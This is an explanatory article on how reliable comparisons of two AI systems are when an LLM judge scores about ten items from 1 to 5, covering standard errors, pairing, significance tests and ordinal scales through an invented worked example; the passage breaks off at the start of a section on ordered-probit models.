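# Comparing AI systems by model-judged 1-to-5 rubric scores on about ten items: how reliable the result is

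## What a higher average on ten items claims

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM) grades the output of another AI system. Developers often use this method to compare two systems. They give both systems the same prompts, have the grading model score each response from 1 to 5, and call the system with the higher average better. There can be as few as ten prompts, and the averages may differ by only a few tenths of a point. Whether such a small difference supports the claim that one system is better depends on what the claim means and how much the scores would change if the whole comparison were repeated.

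### The procedure

A comparison starts with two systems, A and B. A system can be a model, a prompt, or a pipeline that combines a model with search and other software, and A and B may differ by only a sentence of instructions. The tester chooses the items, which are the tasks or prompts given to both systems, and collects one output per item from each system, so ten items yield twenty outputs.

The tester also needs a rubric: written criteria that tell the judge what each score means. The default rubric in Ragas' *Rubric-Based Evaluation*, part of the documentation of an open-source testing library, runs roughly like this:

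| Score | What the response is like |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong throughout; does not deal with the request |
| 2 | Partly accurate, with major errors or gaps |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, but short on clarity, thoroughness or small details |
| 4 | Accurate and clear, with slight omissions or inaccuracies |
| 5 | Fully accurate, clear and thorough |

Descriptions like these anchor the scores, so that a 4 on one item means about the same as a 4 on another. Ragas also has a version for when the tester can supply a reference answer, and it lets testers write a separate rubric for each item.

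The judge is a language model together with its prompt and settings. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of 17 freely downloadable models grading news summaries, used a short and fairly typical prompt. The prompt contains instructions to act as a careful evaluator and reply with a single whole number from 1 to 5, along with the quality to rate (such as coherence), the criterion, the source article and the summary. A small program takes the first valid number from the reply and tries once more if there is none. Some other judges, such as Microsoft's ready-made evaluators for coherence and fluency, return a score from 1 to 5, a pass or fail label, and a sentence of explanation.

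This is pointwise judging, because the prompt contains one output at a time. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, contrast it with pairwise judging, in which the judge receives two candidate texts and picks one. The tester averages each system's ten pointwise scores, and the gap is A's average minus B's.

*Tell Me* (2025) used nearly this method to select a model for its mental well-being assistant. Nine candidate models responded to ten prompts, two judges (GPT-5 and GPT-4o) scored every response from 1 to 10, and the model with the best average was chosen.

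Testers use a model as a judge because open-ended outputs have no answer key. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE compare a text's wording with that of a reference text, but two good summaries of the same medical record may share few words. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, object that such measures respond poorly to factual accuracy and clinical relevance. Human experts can assess both, but they take longer and cost more. The physicians whose ratings the study used took about 600 seconds to grade one summary, while the study's best LLM judge took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers spent about 242 hours on about 3,000 judgments, time worth an estimated $48,500, or around $16 a judgment. The model judge in *DRBench Pro* (2026) graded 2,304 long research reports for $629, or about 27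 cents each.

These tasks differ, so the ratio between the prices is only rough. At 5 to 27 cents a score, judging twenty outputs costs between $1 and $5.50, so the judge's fee is hardly a reason to stop at ten items. The work of writing good items is a more likely reason.

### Ten pairs of scores

The following scores are invented. Systems A and B each produced one output for each of the same ten items, and one judge scored every output once. The last row gives the paired difference, which is A's score minus B's on the same item.

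| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 44 | 4.4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 41 | 4.1 |
| A − B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |

A scores higher on four items and B on one, and they tie on the other five. The 0.3 gap between their averages is a total difference of only three rating points across twenty scores.

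A few changes in scoring would erase A's three-point lead. If the judge had given A a 4 instead of a 5 on items 1, 4 and 7, both systems would average 4.1. Two changes would also be enough if B's 3 on item 9 became a 5 and A's 5 on item 1 became a 4. A single one-point change would shift the gap between the averages by 0.1, to 0.2 or 0.4.

Nineteen of the twenty scores are 4s or 5s. Under the Ragas rubric, the comparison would therefore depend almost entirely on whether a good response has a slight omission or none, and careful readers can easily disagree about that.

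### Three claims in one sentence

The statement "A is better than B" may mean that this judge gave A's ten outputs a higher total score than B's. That is true, and it needs no statistics, because it describes only the scores in the table, 44 for A and 41 for B. It is also of little use to anyone who wants to know how future outputs will compare.

More often the writer means that A does better on items of this kind. A developer choosing between two systems wants to know this, and the table is only evidence for it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen collection of possible items, and uses them to estimate the average over that whole collection.

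NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards institute, makes a related distinction between "benchmark accuracy", or performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy", or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they must account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a fixed test even when the same data don't establish which is better on similar questions. Even a claim about benchmark accuracy goes beyond the recorded scores, because a system may produce different outputs when given the same ten items again.

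The items usually aren't drawn at random. Testers tend to pick them by hand from tasks they had around or found interesting. A calculation that assumes random sampling then applies, at best, to the items the same tester might have picked on another day. If all ten items are easy, no calculation from their scores can show how A and B compare on hard ones.

The most ambitious reading of A's higher average is that people would also rate A's outputs higher. Adding items is not enough to support this reading, because an LLM's ratings can differ from human ratings in a consistent direction. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model an LLM's rating as human preference plus a shift that depends on features of the text, such as its length or tone. If A writes longer responses than B and the judge rewards length more than people do, A gains a little extra on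 item after item, and averaging over a thousand items would not remove that gain. In practice, when Pakull and colleagues replaced a panel of clinical experts with LLM judges, 57.2% of the pointwise categories shifted.

Papers often don't say which claim they intend. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. A paper that reports only two averages has supported only the claim about the outputs it scored, even if its abstract claims more.

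### The statistical vocabulary

In statistics, a population is all the cases a claim covers, and a sample is the cases somebody examined. Here the population is every item of this kind, and the sample is the ten items in the table. The true gap is the average gap over the whole population. Nobody knows it, but 0.3 is an estimate of it.

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. It is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their average, divided by one less than the number of scores. A has four 5s, each 0.6 above its average of 4.4, and six 4s, each 0.4 below it. The squares add up to 2.4, so the variance is 2.4 / 9, or about 0.27. Dividing by nine instead of ten corrects for the scores lying slightly closer to their own average than to the population's. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is measured in rating points. It is 0.52 for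 A and, by the same steps, 0.57 for B.

A single score thus typically lies about half a point from its system's average, which is more than the gap between the systems. A's lead may still be real, because averages vary less than single scores. The standard error measures how much an average varies. It is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data of the same kind.

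The null hypothesis is that the true gap is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less.

"Every other assumption" matters because a p-value can be small when the null hypothesis is false, but also when someone selected the result for its small p-value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). A tester who tries five rubrics and reports the one that favours A most has broken an assumption, even if the arithmetic is right. The paper also lists common misreadings. A p-value of 0.20 does not mean there is a 20% chance that A and B are equally good, since the calculation assumes they are. A large p-value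 also does not show that they are equal. It means that the data would be unsurprising if they were, but the same data may be just as unsurprising if A were somewhat better.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true gap, computed from the sample. If many testers each drew their own ten items and computed an interval by the same valid method, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The 95% describes the method over many uses, not the probability that one particular computed interval contains the true gap. The interval consists of the gaps that a matching test would not reject at the 0.05 level, so an interval that includes zero goes with a p-value above 0.05.

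These definitions are easy to misread. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, among them statisticians and teachers of research methods, and found misreadings in every group.

### Where the variation comes from

The gap of 0.3 depends on several things that could have been different, including the choice of items. Without item 9 the gap would have been 0.22, and without item 3 it would have been 0.44. A new set of ten items could change it even more.

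The outputs could also have differed, because language models usually generate text with some randomness. A system that gets the same prompt twice may write a better response the second time. Miller splits each score into two parts, *s* = *x* + *ε*, where *x* is the average score the system would earn on that item over many attempts and *ε* is the random deviation from that average on a single attempt. For example, A scored 5 on item 1 but might average 4.5 on that item over many attempts.

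The score for a given output can also vary. The same judge can give it a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next, which is rerun noise, and another judge might score it differently. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) counts the prompt template and the temperature (the setting that controls a model's randomness) as part of the choice of judge, since changing either in effect produces a different judge. This choice can change the conclusion, as in *Autorubric* (2026), where a comparison of two research systems on 65 questions gave a p-value of 0.003 under one judge and 0.219 under another. It can also affect scores more than rerun noise does. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, scores for the same output spread two to four times as widely across three judges as across ten runs of one judge.

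Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, combine these sources in a formula for the variance of one system's average. With one output per item and a single judge drawn at random from a panel, it reduces to:

variance of the average = (item variance + output variance + residual variance) / number of items + judge variance

The residual includes rerun noise and whatever the other terms don't cover, such as a judge's tendency to score particular items high or low. Adding items shrinks everything inside the brackets but doesn't change the judge variance. For GPT-5.2 on MindEval, a test of mental-health conversations scored from 1 to 5, Zhu and colleagues estimated variances of 0.021 for items, 0.047 for outputs, 0.207 for the residual and 0.132 for judges. With ten items, the bracketed part would be about 0.03, less than a quarter of the judge variance.

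Some of this error cancels when two systems are compared. A judge that scores every system half a point too high raises A and B equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. Judge-by-system interaction, the tendency of one judge to favour one system more than other judges do across all items, does not cancel. If the judge in the running example favours A by 0.3 of a point on average, that preference accounts for the entire gap, and scoring more items with the same judge would not reveal it. Using other judges might, but Zhu and colleagues measure each judge against the panel's average, so their formula does not capture a bias that the whole panel shares. Detecting a shared bias requires human ratings.

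## Computing the uncertainty of the gap

The ten score pairs are enough to estimate the standard error of the 0.3 gap. The estimate accounts for the choice of items, the randomness of the outputs and the variation in the judge's scores across reruns, because all three make the paired differences vary. It does not account for a consistent judge bias toward A, which would raise every difference by the same amount.

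### Three standard errors

The standard error of one system's average is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the square root of the number of items, *n*:

standard error of an average = standard deviation / √*n*

The standard error is 0.516 / √10 = 0.163 for A and 0.568 / √10 = 0.180 for B. Because of the square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many items.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the standard error can be computed with a shortcut, √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share of right answers. The shortcut doesn't work for rubric scores. Miller points out that Meta also used it for fractional scores in its report on the Llama 3 models, which tends to make the error bars too wide. Converting A's 4.4 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 and applying the shortcut would give a standard error equivalent to 0.45 rating points, nearly three times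 the correct 0.163.

The simplest standard error for the gap combines the two systems' standard errors:

unpaired standard error = √(A's standard error² + B's standard error²)

The uncertainty of the gap is √(0.163² + 0.180²) = 0.243. The formula adds the squares even though the gap is a difference, because an error in either average can change the gap.

The unpaired formula ignores the fact that A and B worked on the same items. The paired formula uses it, by treating the ten differences as a single list of numbers:

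paired standard error = standard deviation of the paired differences / √*n*

The ten differences average 0.3. Four are 0.7 above the average, five are 0.3 below it, and one is 1.3 below it. The squared distances add up to 4.1. Dividing by nine gives a variance of 0.456 and a standard deviation of 0.675, so the paired standard error is 0.675 / √10 = 0.213.

For ten differences, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.262 standard errors to each side of the gap. This multiplier comes from the t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal curve, which allows for the standard deviation being an estimate. The shape of a t distribution depends on its degrees of freedom, here nine, one fewer than the number of differences. The interval is 0.3 ± 2.262 × 0.213, or −0.18 to 0.78.

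The scores are compatible with A being better by more than three quarters of a point or B being better by almost a fifth of a point. Zero lies well inside the interval, so the gap is not statistically significant.

Confidence intervals can overturn the impression that averages give. In an invented example of Miller's, the model Dreadnought beats the model Galleon by 3.1 and 2.7 percentage points on two benchmarks and loses by 2.5 on a third. Only the loss is distinguishable from zero. It comes from a test with 5,000 questions, while the 3.1-point win comes from a test with 164.

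### What pairing removes

Some items are hard for almost any system. If A and B both score low on such an item, both averages fall, but the difference on that item stays small. Pairing removes the difficulty that the two systems share:

variance of the differences = A's variance + B's variance − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the running example, the variance of the per-item differences is 0.267 + 0.322 − 0.133 = 0.456. The correlation, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is 0.23, so pairing helps only a little. An unpaired comparison would need about thirteen items per system to match the precision of these ten pairs. If both systems had the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing would halve the variance of the gap.

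A reader who has only published summaries can still recover the paired standard error, as long as they include the correlation. Miller gives the formula:

paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two averages. Without the correlation or the individual scores, the reader has to use the unpaired figure.

Scores can't be paired when each system invents its own items. If two systems each propose ten research ideas and the judge scores the ideas, A's third idea doesn't correspond to any of B's. Matching the lists by position would be arbitrary, and the order chosen would change the standard error. Suppose the scores in the running example came from such a comparison. The gap would be 0.3 in any order, but the "paired" standard error would be 0.153 if both lists were sorted from highest to lowest and 0.300 if A's highest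 scores were matched with B's lowest.

The tester should use the unpaired standard error of 0.243 in that case. Two separate lists of ten scores have 18 degrees of freedom between them, which lowers the multiplier to 2.101, and the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.81. Sometimes the tester can restore the pairing by giving both systems the same ten topics and asking for one idea on each.

### Question variance and answer variance

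Miller's split of each score into an expected score for the item and a random deviation divides the variance of an average into two parts:

variance of the average = (question variance + answer variance) / *n*

Question variance measures how much a system's expected score differs from item to item. Answer variance measures how much its score on a single item differs from one attempt to the next, averaged over the items. Question variance depends on the kind of task, and a tester can't reduce it without changing what the test is about. Averaging the scores of *K* outputs per item reduces answer variance to 1/*K* of its original size.

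How much extra answers per question help depends on the sizes of the question variance and the answer variance. Miller gives an example where answers are scored right or wrong and a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Question variance is then 1/12 and answer variance is 1/6. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

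Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier answers. Suppose the questions in the same example are true-or-false and the temperature is zero, so that the model always gives its likelier answer. Answer variance disappears, but the model now gets each question either always right or always wrong, which raises question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, the old total. The uncertainty is as large as before, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature may also make the tested system behave differently from the one people will use.

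In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured the size of the two parts, which Miller did not, for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang calls the part from the questions data noise and the part from the answers prediction noise. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half of that due to the answers. Wang suggests that the same questions are hard for models trained on similar data by similar methods. Pairing then cancels much of the question variance, but it can't cancel the answer variance because the random variation in the two models' answers to a question is independent.

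HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how the two remedies combine. Wang's figures are for typical pairs of models that solve about half of the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for *p* < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
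| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The points are percentage points of accuracy. Pairing alone still leaves a large standard error because it doesn't reduce answer variance, and so does averaging alone, since question variance remains.

All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, mostly scored right or wrong, and the paper leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of test. It may be weaker for rubric scores, because a small slip that makes a right answer wrong might only lower a judge's score from 5 to 4. Wang's rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a gap roughly equals the standard error of one model's average is also too low for the running example, giving 0.163 instead of 0.213.

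There is less evidence on outputs scored by a judge, but it also suggests that answer variance is large. In the MindEval estimates by Zhu and colleagues, the variance from GPT-5.2's outputs was more than twice the variance from the items. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a fixed group of three judge models, generating new responses from Claude added 1.6 times as much variance as judging the same responses again. The ratio was 2.0 for Gemini and 3.1 for GPT-5.5 Thinking. According to the paper, these ratios should depend on the number of judges and the detail of the rubric, so they may well be lower with a single judge.

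One output per item is therefore one random draw from the system. The standard error of 0.213 already accounts for this randomness, but with only one draw per item, we can't tell how much of the variance of 0.456 comes from it. If half does, collecting four outputs per item from each system would reduce the variance to 0.285 and the standard error to 0.169. With unlimited outputs, the standard error would fall to 0.151, but if the gap stayed at 0.3, the interval would still include zero, running from −0.04 to 0.64.

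If each system produces several outputs per item, a tester should average each system's scores on an item before computing the standard error. With four outputs per item and ten items, the standard error should therefore come from ten differences. Treating the data as forty differences from separate items would usually make the standard error too small, because the four outputs for an item share whatever makes that item favour A or B.

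### Intervals from a small sample

Many evaluation reports multiply the standard error by 1.96, whatever the number of items. This practice is based on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores follows a nearly normal curve even if the scores themselves do not, provided their variance is finite. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Miller recommends this approach for evaluations with many questions, and the benchmarks in Miller's examples have between 164 and several thousand.

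Another common method is the bootstrap. A computer draws ten differences at random from the ten observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their average. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the percentile bootstrap interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when there are many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

On the running example the three methods give:

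| Method | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| t distribution (2.262) | −0.18 to 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Normal approximation (1.96) | −0.12 to 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Percentile bootstrap | −0.10 to 0.70 | 0.80 |

All three intervals include zero, so the choice between them doesn't change the conclusion here, but it easily could have. If A had won six items by one point each, lost one by one point and tied three, the gap would have been 0.5, with a standard error of 0.224. The normal interval would then run from 0.06 to 0.94, suggesting that A is better, while the t interval would just include zero.

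A method's coverage is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. When the differences are normally distributed, the 95% t interval has exactly 95% coverage, but the 1.96 interval from ten differences has only about 92%. Real scores are not normally distributed, so researchers check coverage by simulation, where they set the true value themselves.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for the central limit theorem), simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated the experiment five times. The normal and bootstrap intervals both covered the true accuracy too rarely, especially in the smaller sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal interval covered it only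 92.5% of the time. In further simulations comparing two models, the intervals had the same weakness whether the models answered the same questions or separate ones.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works with thousands of questions, so they and Miller disagree mainly about mid-sized tests. They don't name a cutoff because it would depend on the data. For small tests they recommend Bayesian intervals, which combine the results with a starting assumption about the likely accuracies. For a single model's accuracy they also recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions.

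Their data are binary, so the size of the failure does not carry over directly to scores from 1 to 5. Part of the failure is specific to right-or-wrong scores. If a model answers all ten questions correctly, the standard deviation of its scores is zero and the normal interval shrinks to a single point, as if its accuracy were certainly 100%. Accuracies just below 100% also cause problems. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026), the coverage of the normal and percentile bootstrap intervals was often below 90%, and sometimes as low as 60%, for high proportions and fewer than 50 cases.

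Arawjo ran simulations with scores from 1 to 5, including some that cluster near the top of the scale as the running scores do. For paired differences on 15 items, the t interval covered the true gap 94.2% of the time and the percentile bootstrap 91.3%. The bootstrap did much worse on paired right-or-wrong data of the same size, with 62.9% coverage. These figures are averages over many scenarios, and in the worst scenario for 1-to-5 scores, the t interval covered the true gap only 74% of the time.

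Rubric scores can also produce an interval of zero width. If A and B had tied on all ten items, the standard deviation of the differences would be zero, and the formula would imply that the true gap is certainly zero. Arawjo prefers a Bayesian interval for paired rubric scores, partly because it is narrower on average. The worst coverage of that interval was 87%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the running example.

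For ten differences, the t interval is still a better default than the normal or bootstrap interval. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the t interval had better coverage than three kinds of bootstrap on every image segmentation measure when there were ten cases. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), the percentile bootstrap interval is too narrow for small samples, so the common practice of saving the bootstrap for small samples and using classical formulas for large ones is backward.

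### Several items from one source

All of these formulas assume that the items are independent. Testers often break this assumption by taking several items from one source, such as three questions about the same contract. If A happens to handle that contract well, it may score higher on all three, so they provide less information than three questions about different contracts.

Statisticians call such a group of items a cluster. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which for a paired comparison is:

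clustered standard error² = ordinary standard error² + (sum of products within clusters) / *n*²

To get the products, the tester subtracts the gap from each paired difference, then multiplies the results for each pair of items in the same cluster and counts each product twice. If both differences are above the gap, or both are below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows.

The correction can be large. Miller found that for Anthropic models on DROP, a test with many questions about each reading passage, it raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for one model's average. The effect on a paired gap may be smaller, since a passage that is hard for both models lowers both scores and so has little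 effect on the gap.

Suppose the ten items in the running example came from five documents, with items 1 and 4 from the first, 7 and 9 from the second, 2 and 3 from the third, 5 and 6 from the fourth, and 8 and 10 from the fifth. All four of A's wins then come from two documents, and the clustered formula raises the standard error from 0.213 to 0.277.

But this formula is unreliable with only five clusters. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still gave poor coverage in small samples. A more cautious method is to average the differences within each document, which leaves five numbers: 1, 1, −0.5, 0 and 0. Their standard error is 0.300, and with four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.776. The interval runs from −0.53 to 1.13, almost twice as wide as the one that treated the ten items as independent.

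An estimate from five documents is also unstable. If neighbouring items had shared a document instead (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on), the clustered formula would have given 0.129 for the same scores. The tester should therefore record which items share a document before looking at the scores, so the results can't influence the grouping.

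## Choosing a significance test for ten score pairs

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.18 to 0.78 and includes zero, so the corresponding t test gives a p-value above 0.05. The three most common alternatives make weaker assumptions, but they all give larger p-values. Ten pairs of whole-number scores with a gap of 0.3 cannot reach significance on any of these four tests, whatever the individual scores are.

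### Four tests of the same differences

The ten paired differences are four 1s, five 0s and one −1. The paired t test divides their average by its standard error, which gives *t* = 0.3 / 0.213 = 1.41. If the true gap were zero and the differences followed a normal curve, *t* would be at least this far from zero about 19% of the time, so *p* = 0.19. This p-value is approximate because the differences take only the values −1, 0 and 1 and so don't follow a normal curve.

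The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. It drops the ties, which leaves four wins for A and one for B, and treats each remaining item as the toss of a fair coin. Five tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes. Six have at least four heads and another six have at least four tails, so *p* = 12/32, or 0.375. The test assumes little beyond independent items, but it doesn't measure the average gap. If A won eight items by one point, lost one by four points and tied one, the average gap would be 0.4 and *p* would be 0.039. Four one-point wins and six ties would give the same gap, but *p* would be 0.125.

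The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences. After dropping ties, the tester ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks of A's wins and losses separately. All five differences in the running example are one point, so each gets the average rank of 3. A's wins total 12 and its loss totals 3. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the null hypothesis were true, which makes every pattern of plus and minus signs equally likely. Because the ranks are all equal here, the calculation is the same as in the sign test, and *p* is again 0.375.

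Many programs switch to a normal approximation when ranks are tied, so they may report a different p-value. For these scores, the approximation gives 0.18, or 0.23 with a standard correction for whole-number data. A tester with ten items should use the exact version of the test.

The exact sign-flip permutation test works on the average difference itself. It assumes that which system produced which output makes no difference, so the labels A and B can be swapped on any item, which flips the sign of that item's difference. Ten items allow 1,024 combinations of swaps, and the p-value is the share of combinations in which the average is at least as far from zero as the observed 0.3. Swapping the labels on a tied item changes nothing, so only 32 combinations are distinct. Of these, 12 have an average that far from zero, so the p-value is again 0.375. The test requires the differences to be symmetrically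 distributed, though not normally distributed. A system that usually wins by one point and occasionally loses by four could have a true average gap of zero and still violate this assumption.

The three exact tests agree only because five items tie and the rest differ by one point. With more varied differences, they would give three different p-values. A tester should choose one test before seeing the scores, because running several and reporting the smallest p-value produces extra false positives.

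### The smallest gap that can be significant

On ten items, a gap of 0.3 means that the differences add up to 3. For a fixed sum, *t* is largest when the differences vary least, which is when the sum of their squares is smallest. The square of a whole number is never smaller than the number itself, so the squares must add up to at least 3. They add up to exactly 3 only if A wins three items by one point and ties the other seven. The variance is then (3 − 10 × 0.3²) / 9 = 0.233, the standard error is 0.153, and *t* is 1.96. Significance requires 2.262, so no set of whole-number scores with a gap of 0.3 on ten items can reach it.

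The common cutoff of 1.96 would give the wrong answer here. Before rounding, *t* is 1.964, so the normal approximation gives *p* = 0.0495, and three wins and seven ties would count as a significant result.

The exact tests are stricter. When A wins *m* items by one point and loses none, the only equally extreme outcome is the one in which B wins all *m*, so *p* = 2 / 2^*m*. Five wins give 0.0625 and six give 0.031. A therefore needs six one-point wins, no losses and a gap of 0.6. The table gives the result when A has only one-point wins and ties:

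| Wins | Gap | *t* | *p*, t test | *p*, exact tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.96 | 0.081 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.45 | 0.037 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.015 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 3.67 | 0.005 | 0.031 |

With four or five wins, the t test finds a significant difference and the exact tests do not. If A and B are equally good, and each item has a 50% chance of a tie and a 25% chance of a one-point win for each system, the t test gives a false positive in 5.3% of comparisons and the exact tests in 0.9%, calculated over all possible results. The t test is therefore close to its intended 5%, while the exact tests are too strict and miss real differences.

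But nearly half of the t test's false positives come from comparisons where the two systems' scores differ on only four items. In those comparisons, the chance that one system or the other wins all four by luck is 12.5%, so a 4–0 result is weak evidence even though its t-test p-value is 0.037.

Simulations by Arawjo with scores from 1 to 5 show the same pattern in somewhat larger comparisons. The false-positive rates below are for 20 items. The last column is the share of real differences that each test detected, averaged over all the sample sizes in the simulations:

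| Test | False positives, 20 items | Real differences detected |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 4.9% | 49% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.5% | 47% |
| Permutation | 2.2% | 43% |
| Sign | 1.9% | 41% |

Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test for rubric scores because it is slightly more conservative than the t test in small samples, doesn't assume a normal distribution and is familiar to most researchers. The table suggests that the choice matters little, since the best and worst tests differ by eight percentage points in detection rate. Adding items would raise the detection rate far more.

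Some statisticians make exact tests less strict by using a mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of results exactly as extreme as the observed one. This lowers the running example's p-value from 0.375 to 0.22. It also halves the p-value when one system has no losses, so five wins would then be enough for significance. Arawjo recommends a mid-p test for right-or-wrong scores, where its false-positive rate in simulations averaged 1.9%.

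The minimum gaps in the first table apply only if each system gets a single whole-number score per item. If each score is an average over several criteria or several runs of the judge, the differences can be fractional and vary much less. For example, if the rubric has four criteria and A leads by 0.25 on eight items and by 0.5 on two, the gap is still 0.3, but *t* is 9 and the exact p-value is 0.002. A published gap of 0.3 on ten items can therefore be significant only if the item scores are finer than whole points.

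### Whether scores from 1 to 5 can be averaged

Rubric scores are ordinal, meaning that they have an order but not necessarily equal steps. The improvement from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the improvement from 4 to 5. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, note that replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would lose no information. But it would change every average and every t test.

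Many researchers switch to the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to avoid treating the steps between scores as equal. Syiem and Velloso object that this doesn't help, because the test subtracts one score from the other before ranking, and subtraction already assumes equal steps. The permutation test has the same weakness. Of the four tests, only the sign test depends purely on which score in each pair is higher.

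Four of the five untied items in the running example involve the step from 4 to 5, and item 9 involves the step from 3 to 4. If the step from 4 to 5 were worth half a point, the t test would give a p-value of 0.17, and if it were worth two points, the p-value would be 0.24. The sign test would give 0.375 in both cases. For these scores, the dispute about ordinal data doesn't affect the conclusion.

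Treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced can matter elsewhere. Syiem and Velloso rely on a 2018 paper by Liddell and Kruschke, who found that doing so can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two groups. Howcroft and Rieser made a similar case in 2021 for human ratings of generated text, concluding from simulations that studies which treat these ratings as evenly spaced are even less likely to detect real differences than researchers had thought.

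Norman, however, argued in 2010 that t tests and similar methods are robust enough for rating scales, even with small samples and skewed data. That year, de Winter and Dodou simulated two independent groups answering a five-point question, using 14 distributions of answers. The t test and its rank-based counterpart usually had similar power, and neither test's false-positive rate rose more than three percentage points above the intended 5%.

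The two sides partly disagree about what "no difference" means. De Winter and Dodou measured false positives by drawing both groups from the same distribution of answers. Liddell and Kruschke assume that each answer reflects a continuous underlying quality. They count a false positive when two groups have the same average quality but different average scores, which can happen if quality varies more in one group than in the other.

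For example, suppose a response scores 5 if its underlying quality is above 0, 4 if it is between −1 and 0, and so on down in steps of one. B's quality averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and A's averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 2. A is better on average, but its average score is 4.3 and B's is 4.6, because A's best responses can't score above 5 while its worst ones score 3 or less.

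If the rubric describes what users need, a response far above the standard for a 5 may add no value, and the system with more 5s is the better choice. If the tester cares about underlying quality, the higher average in this case belongs to the wrong system. Either way, a table of how often each system received each score would show the difference in spread, and with ten items it takes up little space.

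Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 human-computer interaction conference and found that 319 of 527 tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps between scale points. They recommend ordinal regression, which appeared only ten times in the sample. Their example of its benefits is not very strong. They reanalysed a virtual-reality study that had found no effect of training method on nine workload ratings, and found two significant differences with an ordinal model (p = 0.019 and 0.037). But the reanalysis made 27 comparisons (three training methods against a fourth on each of the nine ratings), and one or two of these would be expected to give p-values below 0.05 by chance.

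### An ordered-probit model of the running scores

The best-known form of ordinal regression is the ordered-probit model. It assumes that every output has an underlying quality, that quality is normally distributed, and that cutpoints divide the quality scale into scores. For example, an output scores 4 if its quality lies between the cutpoint separating 3 from 4 and the one separating 4 from 5. The model estimates the cutpoints from the data, so the steps between scores need not be equal.

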